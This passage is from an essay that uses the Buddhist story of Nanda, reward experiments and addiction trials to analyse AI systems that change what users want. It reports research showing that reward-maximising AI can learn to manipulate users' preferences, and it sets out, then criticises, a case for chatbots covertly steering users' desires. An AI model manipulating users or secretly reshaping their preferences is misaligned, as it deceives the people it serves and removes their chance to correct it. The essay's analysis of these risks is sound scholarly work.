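The Udāna is harder to classify because Nanda keeps the guarantee until he is an arahat. When he feels ashamed, he may be sensing for the first time that he is practising for the wrong kind of reason. Or he may only want to stop his friends laughing, in which case he starts his retreat with two borrowed motives instead of one.

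So Callard's account describes the second half of Nanda's change but cannot justify the first. Her good student sets out to change herself and uses early rewards to help her do it. Nanda at first wants only the reward, while the Buddha intends the change. Because Nanda adopts that project partway through, he cannot look back and recognise it as his own from the start, as Callard's student can.

Callard also expects the change to be slow. Thomason explains in a review of *Aspiration* that people who become parents usually spend time imagining it and watching other people's children, and the moment they decide is only one step in a longer process. Aśvaghoṣa gives Nanda two violent changes of heart, in heaven and after Ānanda's warning, but neither frees him. The long training that follows looks more like the slow change Callard describes.

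Some readers find her learners implausible. Wolfson objects in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* that they respect what they are pursuing intellectually but don't desire it. He calls them "curiously anhedonic", meaning that they seem to enjoy nothing. Nanda, by contrast, has plenty of desire and, at first, hardly any respect for the training. If Wolfson is right that respect alone moves few people, a teacher has some reason to begin with what the pupil already wants.

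Callard and Wolfson both discuss the case of Alcibiades, the brilliant young Athenian who pursued Socrates. In Plato's *Symposium*, Alcibiades says that Socrates is the only man who has ever made him feel ashamed, but that when he leaves Socrates, he gives in to his love of popularity. Nanda was just as ashamed, but he went off to practise. Shame evidently leads to the better motive only when the person has some way to act on it.

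### Children who drew for an award

Philosophers can show that the change is possible, but not how often it happens or whether rewards help. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett reported the classic experiment in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (1973). They observed children at a nursery school and picked 51 who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised one group a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon for drawing, gave a second group the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and gave a third group nothing.

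A week or two later the pens were back in the classroom, with no certificates on offer. The children who had drawn for a promised certificate now spent about 9 per cent of their free time drawing, compared with about 17 per cent for those who had received none and about 18 per cent for those who had received one as a surprise. Receiving a certificate doesn't explain the difference, since the surprise group got one too. The most likely explanation is that the children who had agreed to draw for a certificate came to see drawing as something they did for certificates.

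Psychologists call this the undermining effect, and many have since looked for it. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999). Their main measure was free choice, usually how long people kept at a task after the reward had ended and they were free to do something else. They reported effects as *d*, the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups, measured in standard deviations.

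Rewards reduced free choice by 0.40 standard deviations when given for doing a task, 0.36 for finishing it, and 0.28 for doing it well. An effect of 0.40 would put the average rewarded person at about the 34th percentile of the unrewarded group, a noticeable but moderate drop. Rewards reduced reported interest less, by 0.15 for doing the task and 0.17 for finishing it. Praise increased both free choice and reported interest.

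Judy Cameron and David Pierce had reached a much milder conclusion from about 100 studies in 1994. In *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (1996), they insisted that rewards do harm only under very restricted, easily avoided conditions. Deci, Koestner and Ryan called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001). Cameron, Banko and Pierce called the harm a myth in the subtitle of *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* (2001). When Cameron cited a further analysis by her group, Deci, Ryan and Koestner complained in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* (2001) that it appeared to repeat the errors of the first three.

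The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Much of the dispute concerned dull tasks, which Cameron and Pierce had first averaged together with interesting ones. Deci's group objected that a reward can't undermine interest in a task people already find dull. When Cameron's group analyzed the two kinds of task separately, they found that rewards increased free choice on dull tasks. On interesting tasks they too found harm, but only when the reward was tangible, promised beforehand and only loosely tied to how well people did.

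The Buddha's offer meets all three of those conditions. He promises the nymphs in advance, they are a tangible reward, and Nanda only has to keep to the holy life, not excel at it. But Nanda finds the holy life miserable, so he has no interest in it for the reward to undermine. On this evidence, the offer was fairly safe to make to Nanda, though it would have been a bad one to make to a monk who already loved meditation.

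### Rewards as a way in

Bardach and Murayama (2025), in *The role of rewards in motivation*, use the same distinction to reconcile the two sides. They propose that an outside reward can be an "entry point" for someone who would otherwise never begin. Once people start learning, they notice gaps in what they know, see more value in the subject and feel more able to go on. Each of these makes further learning more rewarding, so people can eventually keep learning without the stickers or prizes that got them started.

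A reward that is useful at first can do harm later. If it is too conspicuous once people enjoy the activity, they may start to wonder whether they are doing it for the reward. Bardach and Murayama therefore advise teachers to withdraw rewards neither too early nor too late.

Ānanda makes Nanda ask himself this question before Nanda has come to enjoy the practice, so there is no enjoyment to disturb. Nanda's mind does leave the practice for a while, as Bardach and Murayama would predict of someone who loses his reward too early. Unusually, he comes back, because Ānanda's argument against the reward is also a reason to want liberation. A child who is told that there are no more stickers for spelling gets no such reason to keep learning.

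Bardach and Murayama admit that their idea still has little evidence behind it. They cite an experiment in which people who were offered a bonus for their next task expected to enjoy it less but then enjoyed it more, though other researchers have found the opposite. They also cite Acland and Levy (2015), who paid people to exercise and found that they kept exercising more after the payments stopped. Acland and Levy attributed this to habit, but a person can have a habit without valuing it much.

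Psychologists also disagree about whether one motive can turn into another. In Deci and Ryan's theory, a person can accept an outside reason so fully that it becomes his own, but he still acts for a result and never simply for enjoyment. Bardach and Murayama think the brain handles external rewards and enjoyment in much the same way, so one kind of motive can become the other. Nanda's story doesn't clearly support either view, because he loses his desire for the nymphs and acquires a love of the training without the first turning into the second.

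### Paying people to stay off drugs

In contingency management, a clinic pays people with a drug problem to abstain. This is closer to Nanda's case than drawing or chess are, because the reward is meant to overcome a desire the person already has. In the usual voucher version, the patient gives urine samples several times a week. Each clean sample earns a voucher, and the vouchers increase in value with each consecutive clean sample. A positive or missed sample resets the value to its starting level. In a cheaper version, a clean sample earns draws from a bowl of prize slips.

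The payments work while they last. Hypatia Bolívar and colleagues (2021) pooled trials of patients taking medication for opioid addiction. At the end of treatment, the patients whom clinics had paid to avoid stimulants such as cocaine did better than the comparison groups by 0.70 standard deviations, a large effect for an addiction treatment.

The payment has to depend on abstinence. Stephen Higgins and colleagues (2000) gave vouchers to 70 people who were dependent on cocaine and receiving counselling. Half received vouchers only for samples free of cocaine, and the others received them regardless of their results. The first group abstained more during treatment and in the year after it, so the benefit did not come only from the extra money or attention.

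Most of the benefit fades once the payments end. Lois Benishek and colleagues (2014) found that the prize-bowl version had a moderate effect at the end of treatment but no detectable effect six months later. But Meredith Ginley and colleagues (2021) combined 23 trials that had tested patients for drugs up to a year after treatment, typically at about 24 weeks, and found that the odds of abstinence were 1.22 times as high for people who had been paid (95 per cent confidence interval 1.01 to 1.44). If 30 in 100 people in a comparison group were abstinent, about 34 in 100 of those who had been paid would be.

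That is a small effect, and the interval barely excludes no effect. But many of the comparison groups had received therapy or other serious treatment. Longer programmes also had better lasting results. The results for smokers are better still. In the 2025 update of a Cochrane review by Caitlin Notley and colleagues, people offered incentives were about one and a half times as likely as others to have quit six months or more later.

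None of these trials shows why some people stay abstinent. The vouchers may keep a patient off cocaine for long enough to find work, repair a marriage or benefit from counselling. The promise of the nymphs may have helped Nanda in the same way, by keeping him a monk. Without it, he would have been at home with Sundarī when Ānanda came to talk.

### Where Nanda differs from the patients

Clinics choose rewards that don't feed the addiction. In the early voucher programmes, staff bought the goods for patients and could refuse requests that conflicted with treatment. Clinics came closest to the Buddha's method when they rewarded opioid patients for clean samples with take-home doses of methadone, itself an opioid. But patients take methadone in steady doses to reduce their craving, whereas the sight of the nymphs made Nanda's much worse.

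The child also gets to eat the candy and the patient to spend the voucher, but Nanda never receives a nymph. In Aśvaghoṣa's poem, he rejects the reward before the training that frees him. Neither the poem nor the Udāna describes Nanda gradually coming to love the holy life because it was earning him nymphs. The experiments give little reason to expect that either, since rewards most reliably produce the behaviour they are given for.

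The texts say Nanda became an arahat, a person free of all craving, and none of this research measures that. Researchers time how long a child draws, ask people how interesting a task was, or test patients' urine for drugs. A patient can pass every drug test while thinking about cocaine all day, much as Nanda in canto 11 kept the rules while pining for the nymphs. Some trials also ask patients about craving, but a lower score shows only that they report less of it.

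## AI systems that can change what their users want

Software that people use every day has more ways to change what they want than a clinic that gives patients vouchers for staying off cocaine. A recommender system picks their next video, and a chatbot can discuss their plans, praise them and remember what worked last time. Some companies build such software to relieve distress or improve wellbeing. It can do this by helping people get what they want, or by changing what they want to something easier to get. If a developer rewards a system for its users' satisfaction, and changing their desires raises their satisfaction, training will tend to produce a system that changes their desires, even if nobody programs it to.

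*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, which it can do better by soothing her worries about her health than by constantly encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling truly satisfied, though her earlier self might be horrified.

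The Buddha also changed Nanda's desires, but he did so to free him from craving, a goal that did not depend on what Nanda wanted. Alice's assistant has only the goal of satisfying her, and it can change what satisfies her. When a system can influence the preferences people use to judge it, which preferences should count?

### A model in which the person changes too

Engineers often describe a system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process. The process consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a fixed reward function that scores every step. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

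Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", written θ, to the Markov decision process. It covers anything that affects how the person evaluates things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function. An action can change both the world and θ, and the new θ determines which reward function applies at the next step. They call this a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

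If one policy is best according to every θ the person could reach, the choice is clear. Otherwise the case is "normatively ambiguous". In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob as he is now scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. A system that maximizes the total of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

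Most readers will side with the original Bob, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same numbers. The mathematics would be identical if the system were freeing Bob from an addiction, so the reason for trusting one Bob over the other has to come from outside the model.

### Ten evenings

In an invented example of desire steering, a man spends his evenings watching short videos. A wellbeing app can leave him alone, or it can try to attach him to a streak, a count of the consecutive evenings on which he has completed a small task in the app, and later wean him off it so that he wants neither the videos nor the streak. Over ten evenings, he spends three on the streak and seven free of both if the plan works, but all ten on the streak if it stalls.

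The table gives the value of each kind of evening and each ten-evening course to the man as he is at first, as someone who loves streaks, and as someone free of both desires.

| | Original self | Streak-loving self | Freed self |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evening of videos | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| One evening on the streak | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| One evening of neither | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Left alone: ten videos | 40 | 0 | −20 |
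| Successful steering: three streak, seven free | 3 | 22 | 21 |
| Stalled steering: ten streak | 10 | 50 | 0 |

Each version of the user most prefers the course that produces him. The original user prefers ten evenings of videos, the one who has come to love the streak prefers ten evenings of keeping it up, and the freed one prefers the course that freed him.

A user's later approval, or retrospective endorsement, cannot by itself justify steering him, because he would approve of whatever happened. If the app frees him from his craving, he will thank it, much as Nanda thanks the Buddha. But he will also thank it if he ends up stuck on his streak, and he would have been glad if it had left him alone.

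A defender might reply that the freed man is the best judge because he has lived all three ways, while the streak-lover knows only two. That experience counts for something, but he has it only because his stage came last. An app that led a contented man from free evenings to a streak and then to videos would also leave him with experience of all three.

The totals alone can't settle the matter either. The streak-lover's 50 is larger than the freed man's 21 only if both selves use the same scale. If the freed man's values were three times as large, his total would be 63. Stretching one self's scale never changes how that self ranks the courses, so the problem with endorsement remains.

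### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should aim for when preferences change. The next table applies them to the man and his app. It assumes that the first evening on the streak turns him into the streak-lover and that the third frees him if steering works.

| Definition | How it scores a course | What it selects here |
|---|---|---|
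| Real-time reward | Each evening by the self he is that evening | Stalled steering (46, against 40 for leaving him alone and 32 for success) |
| Final reward | Every evening by the self he ends up as | Stalled steering (50, against 40 and 21) |
| Initial reward | Every evening by the original self | Leaving him alone |
| Natural shifts reward | By the selves he would have been without the app | Leaving him alone |
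| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the app may not alter how his wants develop | Leaving him alone |
| Myopic reward | One evening at a time, ignoring later ones | Leaving him alone |
| Privileged reward | By one self whom the designer trusts | Whatever that self prefers |
| ParetoUD | Only courses that no self finds worse than the app doing nothing | Leaving him alone |

The app's designers would regard the stalled course as a failure, yet two of the eight definitions select it, and both are close to common practice. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards, typically add up clicks as users make them, which amounts to real-time reward. Chatbot developers ask people to rate responses after reading them, which resembles final reward. The app frees the man only if its designer has decided beforehand to trust his freed self.

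Planning less far ahead helps in this case. After four evenings the stalled course and the videos are level at 16 points each on the real-time measure, and the streak pulls ahead on the fifth. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. In these cases, a system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will influence the person if his long-run average score afterwards is higher than any he could reach without the influence.

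Planning only a short way ahead has its own dangers, though. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

Sticking to a person's initial wishes isn't safe either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him even after it finds that he hates the life. Rewarding a system for satisfying a person's initial wishes can also lock him in, because the system will try to pull him back if he later changes his mind for good reasons.

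The paper's own proposal, Pareto-unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD), is the most cautious. It requires a course of action that none of a person's possible selves finds worse than doing nothing, and that cannot be improved for one self without making another worse off. When the selves disagree sharply, doing nothing may be the only option that qualifies.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight definitions either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical, and they doubt that anyone will find a definitive one. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. Their analysis also assumes exact knowledge of how a person's preferences will change, which no real developer has.

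### Limits on influence, and the risk of standing still

Later researchers have tried to restrict how a system may change people, instead of choosing one self for it to serve. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) allows a system to improve a person's wellbeing only within five limits. The system must not put his immediate wants too far at odds with his deeper values. The person he ends up as must not regret the course too much. His preferences must not move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have been. The system must not add to the factual errors behind his preferences, and when it is unsure what he wants, it should keep his options open.

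The limit on regret is a form of retrospective endorsement, and the man stuck on his streak easily meets it. The limit on movement can, strangely, rule out the course that frees him while allowing the one that leaves him hooked. Suppose the app measures the distance between two selves as the straight-line distance between their three evening values, and adds up the man's distance from his original self over the ten evenings. The stalled course then totals about 52 units and the successful one about 59, so a limit of 55 would allow only the stalled course.

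The limit on factual error is more useful because it doesn't depend on trusting a particular self. It would count against the Buddha in Aśvaghoṣa's poem, who lets Nanda believe that heaven lasts forever. But it applies only to facts, and the man's three selves could agree on every fact about videos and still want different things.

Kanwal and Tran concede that comparing a person's preferences with those they would have had without the system is inadequate when their existing preferences reflect addiction or other harm. They say intervention may then be needed to preserve the person's agency. A wellbeing app is meant for roughly these cases, and its designer would have to decide which desires call for intervention.

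*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) examines the opposite danger, that an assistant may hold people to what they used to value. In its mathematical model, each user has an assistant that keeps a running average of his past values and pulls him towards it, while he also learns from changing circumstances. In the simplest version, with one user and steady change, he lags behind the change by (α + λ) / (λ × w) steps, where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its average, and w is how fast he learns.

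With the paper's default settings of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, the user is 40 steps behind, twice the 20 steps he would be behind without the assistant's pull. If the assistant fully updated its picture of him at every step, the lag would fall to 22. An assistant therefore does much less harm if it keeps up with its user than if it serves an old version of him.

The model assumes that each set of circumstances has a set of values that suits it best, so it counts any lag between a change in circumstances and a change in values as a loss. This assumption is reasonable for norms that help people coordinate in a changing economy. It would not help the man with the videos, because his selves disagree about which values are best for him.

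*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes "legitimate" changes of moral preference, which AI systems should follow, from changes they might do better to ignore. A change is legitimate, for instance, when a person's later decisions reflect fuller deliberation. Telling the two apart requires knowing what caused the change, and the man's scores don't show that. He might give up videos because he has thought about how he spends his evenings, or because he has become preoccupied with a counter on a screen.

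### Preferences about changing one's preferences

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, propose asking people about such causes. They distinguish two kinds of preference that a list of likes and dislikes leaves out. A meta-preference is about what one's preferences are or will be, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences form. For example, the smoker might welcome therapy but object to being cured by a trick.

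The original self values an evening of videos at 4, but he may also wish that he didn't want them. On the first evening, the app could ask him whether he wants help, whether he accepts a streak as the means, and whether he is willing to risk getting stuck on it. If he agrees, there is a reason to steer him that doesn't depend on his approving afterwards. Patients who join a voucher programme give similar agreement, but Nanda never had the chance to do so before he saw the nymphs.

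Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that subliminal methods violate autonomy because they leave a person unable to understand why he has his preferences. His argument rules out secretly inducing an addiction but allows people to work deliberately on their own character. An openly explained streak in an app would fall somewhere between the two.

The proposal has limits. A preference about one's preferences is still a preference, so a system that can change what the man wants may also be able to change what he wants to want. People can also change their minds about which of their preferences should count. Alice, for example, first tells her assistant to ignore her future requests and later tells it to ignore that instruction.

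Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary desire. They also don't accept that a person's true preferences must be those he forms after calm, well-informed reflection, because some people feel most themselves when they are emotional. Many people have probably never thought about how they would like their desires to change, so if an app asks them, the wording of its question may create their answer.

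### How strongly AI systems influence people now

These problems would matter less if AI systems had little influence on people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested that influence in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes.

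The AI systems beat ordinary people by 8.2 points and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Practising against the AI only narrowed the gap. The debaters drew level only when the researchers limited the AI to a human's message length and writing speed. The AI probably had an advantage because it gave more information, normally making about 37 checkable claims per conversation but only about 12 when slowed down. People could barely tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate.

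The AI also led people to give more to charity. In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. One conversation evidently changes most people's opinions for a while but has little lasting effect. The experiments don't show what a year of daily conversations would do.

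In those experiments, the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, looked for unintended influence. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed not to recommend a decision or promote any value. The others read a fixed list of considerations that the same three systems had generated.

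Participants who had talked to a chatbot then gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones, mainly to values such as achievement and power. The difference was small to moderate (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) and had mostly disappeared by the next task, which everyone did without a chatbot. People's opinions of the chatbot did not predict whose priorities had shifted, so a company that asked users for their opinions would have missed the effect.

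Other effects have lasted longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a bot instructed to change people's moral judgments changed them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. Tomašev and colleagues cite work by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20 per cent for at least two months. But these conversations changed judgments and beliefs, and a person who stops believing that videos relax him may still want to watch them.

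Attachment to the chatbot itself is closer to craving. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Across these groups, people who used it more reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on it, and less time with other people. However, participants chose how long to talk beyond a short daily minimum, so people who were already lonely may have talked more.

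In *The Ethics of Generative AI*, the philosopher Michael Klenk (2025) describes a woman who confides in a chatbot as an old friend, one that reassured her when she lost her job. Klenk argues that coherent, responsive language invites people to treat it as coming from someone, even when they know it doesn't. If he is right, telling users they are talking to a machine won't prevent attachment, because the attachment doesn't depend on believing the machine is a person.

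### The law and the developers' rules

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the technique distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A system can break the rule through its effects, whatever its developer intended. A separate clause bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. In the draft that Franklin and colleagues quoted in 2022, the ban on manipulation mentioned only subliminal techniques.

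Because the ban requires significant harm, it does little to restrain a system that manipulates people for their own good. The European Commission's guidelines on the article, also from February 2025, are not binding, but they include a very similar case, in which a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people give up habits such as smoking. The Commission considers significant harm unlikely in that case because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. In another example, a wellbeing chatbot pushes vulnerable users into dangerous exercise, and the ban applies even if its provider did not intend this. The man's app would probably be lawful whether its plan worked or stalled, since ten evenings spent on a streak are hardly significant harm.

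Anthropic sets a stricter standard in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, which treats manipulation as wrong even when it does no harm. Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. It should basically never deceive anyone, even with white lies or technically true statements meant to leave a false impression. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should suspect that something has gone wrong.

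The constitution also asks Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and to encourage only reliance that they would endorse on reflection. This last test is better than asking whether a user approves afterwards, because he can approve of his streak without having reflected on it. But he can only reflect as one of his three selves, and they may still disagree.

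OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in late 2025, bars the company's models from steering users to serve the models' own agenda, including by psychological manipulation or concealing relevant facts. It also asks them to support users' ties to other people and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. Like Anthropic's constitution, it describes how a company wants its models to behave, but training does not guarantee that they will.

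Under either document, a chatbot running the man's app should not hide what the streak is for. Telling him might not spoil the plan, because many people know that a streak counter is there to bring them back and still don't like to break the streak.

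## Arguments for and against taking the story as a precedent for AI

A chatbot that treated a user as the Buddha treats Nanda in Aśvaghoṣa's poem would break Anthropic's rules for Claude on deception and hidden influence. Someone who thinks such rules are too strict could cite Nanda's story as a case where hidden influence did a person a great deal of good. The story is a precedent for AI only if something justified the Buddha's conduct and the same justification could apply to an AI system.

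### Buddhist writers on AI

Buddhists have started to apply the idea of skilful means to AI, though mostly to the machines themselves rather than to what they might do to people. In *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?*, Travagnin (2026) asks whether AI is a skilful means or a *kalyāṇamitra*, a "virtuous friend" who guides a practitioner towards awakening. Her example is Xian'er, a Chinese robot monk. Its makers wanted to attract visitors to the temple and bring Buddhism to the modern world, but some young practitioners now talk and practise with it, so it has become something of a friend as well.

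Xian'er is fairly harmless as a lure, because visitors can see that it is a robot and go home when they like. An AI that acts as a virtuous friend has more influence, and people can evidently become attached to one. The blogger melpine reports in *Robo-Monks* that a Zen centre in New York held a memorial service and a 49-day memorial period for an AI companion named Data.

Opinions differ on whether a machine could have a teacher's qualities. Mauricio Hondaku, in *A.I., Yogacara, and the Mind That Was Never Only Ours*, calls AI a new surface for the Buddha's teaching if people design it with enough care. A writer in the Buddhist magazine *Tricycle* doubts that anyone could build a Buddhist ethic of virtue into AI, and thinks the proposal to redefine intelligence as care may be inadequate and come too late.

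In *The Xeno Sutra*, Shanahan, Das and Thurman (2025) take a more hopeful view of what AI can write. They had ChatGPT compose a fictional sūtra and picked the most striking of four versions. They argue that readers can receive it as a valid teaching, if not quite an authentic one. They think a text gains value from the depth of the commentary it prompts, so it doesn't need an awakened author. But managing someone's desires is different from writing a text they can put down, and being able to write a good sūtra doesn't qualify an AI to do it.

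None of these writers argues from Nanda's story, so the comparison below is an analysis of how far the story could support AI steering, not an account of an existing debate.

### A prompt that puts suffering first

A defender of AI steering would want a system that cares more about suffering than about rules. In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) propose something close to this. Their "contemplative AI" would have four Buddhist-inspired principles built in: mindfulness (monitoring one's own reasoning), emptiness (holding goals and beliefs lightly), non-duality (not setting oneself against others) and boundless care for all beings.

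In their prompt for boundless care, Laukkonen and colleagues tell a model to make relieving suffering its basic criterion for interpreting rules, and to "remain flexible in applying rules". Much the same reasoning excuses the bodhisattvas who break moral rules to help people. Laukkonen and colleagues also want a caring system to recognise when suffering is necessary for a longer-term goal, as it can be in raising a child, and Dhammapāla could have said the same about the purge. But they warn against "dumb compassion", in which a helper doesn't understand what causes the distress or becomes attached to being the helper.

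They tested the principles on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, using 100 requests from AILuminate, a set designed to draw out harmful answers. GPT-4o answered each request as written and again under each of six contemplative prompts. It also graded the answers from 0 to 100. The average score was 59.4 for the unmodified requests, 71.6 with boundless care and 74.7 with all four principles combined. Combining the principles improved on the unmodified requests by nearly a full standard deviation, which is large.

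It is hard to know what caused the improvement. Wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance made up 40 per cent of the grade, and the contemplative prompts more or less ask for these qualities. Laukkonen and colleagues compared their prompts only with no prompt at all, so a plain reminder to think about possible harm might have worked as well. The emptiness prompt, which tells the model to treat its directives as guidelines rather than "fixed imperatives", raised the average by only 5.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.19). The boundless care prompt also asks for flexibility, but combines it with concern for everyone affected. The results give little reason to think that flexibility about rules made the answers safer.

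The pilot also didn't test whether a caring model would deceive someone for their own good or try to change what they want. One published example is close to the second question. A man asks for psychological tricks to stop his girlfriend leaving him. In the ordinary answer, the model declines and suggests an honest conversation or counselling. In the contemplative answer, it tells him that grasping increases suffering for everyone involved, and suggests that he observe his fear without acting on it. This is an attempt to loosen an attachment, but the man can see what the model is doing and disagree, so it is closer to Ānanda's talk with Nanda than to the trip to heaven.

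Sprigler, Bogard and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Contemplative LLM*, cite this line of work as early evidence that contemplative prompts can improve cooperation and reduce ethical violations. They are building software to compare models and prompts in mental health, but the part for contemplative prompts is unfinished. They also note that a new model can make earlier findings obsolete almost immediately, which is a good reason not to rely on a pilot with GPT-4o.

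### The case for a licence

Aśvaghoṣa's version of the story gives the strongest support for treating it as a precedent, because the Buddha turns to the nymphs only after sermons and lectures have failed. The method suits Nanda, who ignores talk about women in general but responds at once to beauty. His new desire lasts only until Ānanda speaks to him. The Buddha has no craving of his own to satisfy, and Nanda later thanks him specifically for the method.

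An AI system might meet some of these conditions. After a year of conversations, an assistant may know which arguments a user has heard and ignored. It has no body, so it has no lust or hunger that the user could satisfy. It could introduce a substitute desire, watch whether the old one fades, and then start removing the substitute. Many gamblers already know that the bookmaker wins in the long run, so explaining the odds again may help them as little as the monk's lectures helped Nanda.

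The defender can also deny that leaving people alone leaves them free. Aśvaghoṣa made this point about Nanda, a happy husband, but it is more convincing about a man whose phone is full of betting offers. Other people are already making money by influencing his desires, and an assistant that stays neutral does nothing to counter them. This argument also has the advantage that people can accept it without accepting the Buddhist view of craving.

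*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) partly supports the defender. The paper, by a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI should help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. People often prefer flattery to truth or a quick answer to understanding, so satisfying their preferences doesn't always serve them. A good assistant would sometimes resist a passing wish that conflicts with a goal the user has stated. The paper compares such an assistant to a lawyer or doctor, whose clients want more than obedience but keep the final choice.

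But they distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to help him live up to his own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces those goals. By this standard the ordination and the trip to heaven were impositions. Nanda receives consented guidance only after he releases the Buddha from his guarantee and asks for the teaching.

The conditions for a licence are also less useful than they look, because two of them depend on the future. When the Buddha showed Nanda the nymphs, the new desire had not yet passed and Nanda had not yet approved. A Buddha may foresee that both will happen, but anyone else has to act on hope and find out later whether they had a licence.

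### The case for a warning

The texts say that the Buddha could read minds and knew people's temperaments, and no AI system can claim either ability. An assistant can infer a good deal from what a user types and when, and defenders of the precedent will point out that doctors also work from outward signs. But a doctor normally tells the patient what he suspects, and the patient can correct him. A system that secretly steers someone gives up this correction, although it needs it more than the Buddha did.

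Mistakes are more serious when a system has many users. A system that judges 95 per cent of a million users correctly still misjudges 50,000. If few people need a substitute craving, as seems likely given that the Buddha offers one to a single monk, a larger share of the people the system selects will be selected wrongly. Suppose that the treatment would help 2 per cent of the million, or 20,000 people, and that the system classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly. It will select 19,000 people whom the treatment would help and 49,000 whom it would not, so about 72 per cent of the people it steers will be people it should have left alone.

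The defender's best reply is that human counsellors make mistakes too, perhaps more of them, and that a million people might fare even worse without help. A treatment that worked 95 per cent of the time would do more good than harm if each failure did less than 19 times as much harm as each success did good. This is a serious argument for offering help on a large scale, but a weaker one for hidden help, because the people harmed have not accepted the risk and may never learn what went wrong. A single system may also make the same mistake with everyone of a certain kind, which is less likely with many different counsellors.

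A company that earns money from the time people spend in its app may also profit from the substitute craving, because a user who gets stuck on the substitute is worth more to it than one who loses interest in both. The company then has a reason to carry out the Buddha's first step, replacing the original craving, but to neglect the next, ending the substitute. This incentive remains even if the software has no greed of its own, since people who need revenue decide what to train it for.

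A defender could answer that a health service or a charity might run the assistant, or that users might pay a flat fee. The Buddhist order also gained from Nanda, who became a monk and later a preacher, and few readers think this alone condemns the Buddha. Laukkonen and colleagues foresee companies calling a product compassionate just to sell it, and suggest independent certification, like the labels on organic food. An auditor could check how a company earns its money and how many users it weans off the substitute. The objection therefore applies only to assistants with certain business models.

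Another objection to the precedent is the lack of consent, since Nanda refused ordination and nobody asked Sundarī. An AI system could do better than the Buddha here, because many users ask for help, and a gambler's family will often be glad if he gets it. But a user who asks for help has not agreed to every method, and his wife's approval of the result is not his consent. The story also gives less support to a defense of the AI the more that defense relies on the user's request, because Nanda made no such request.

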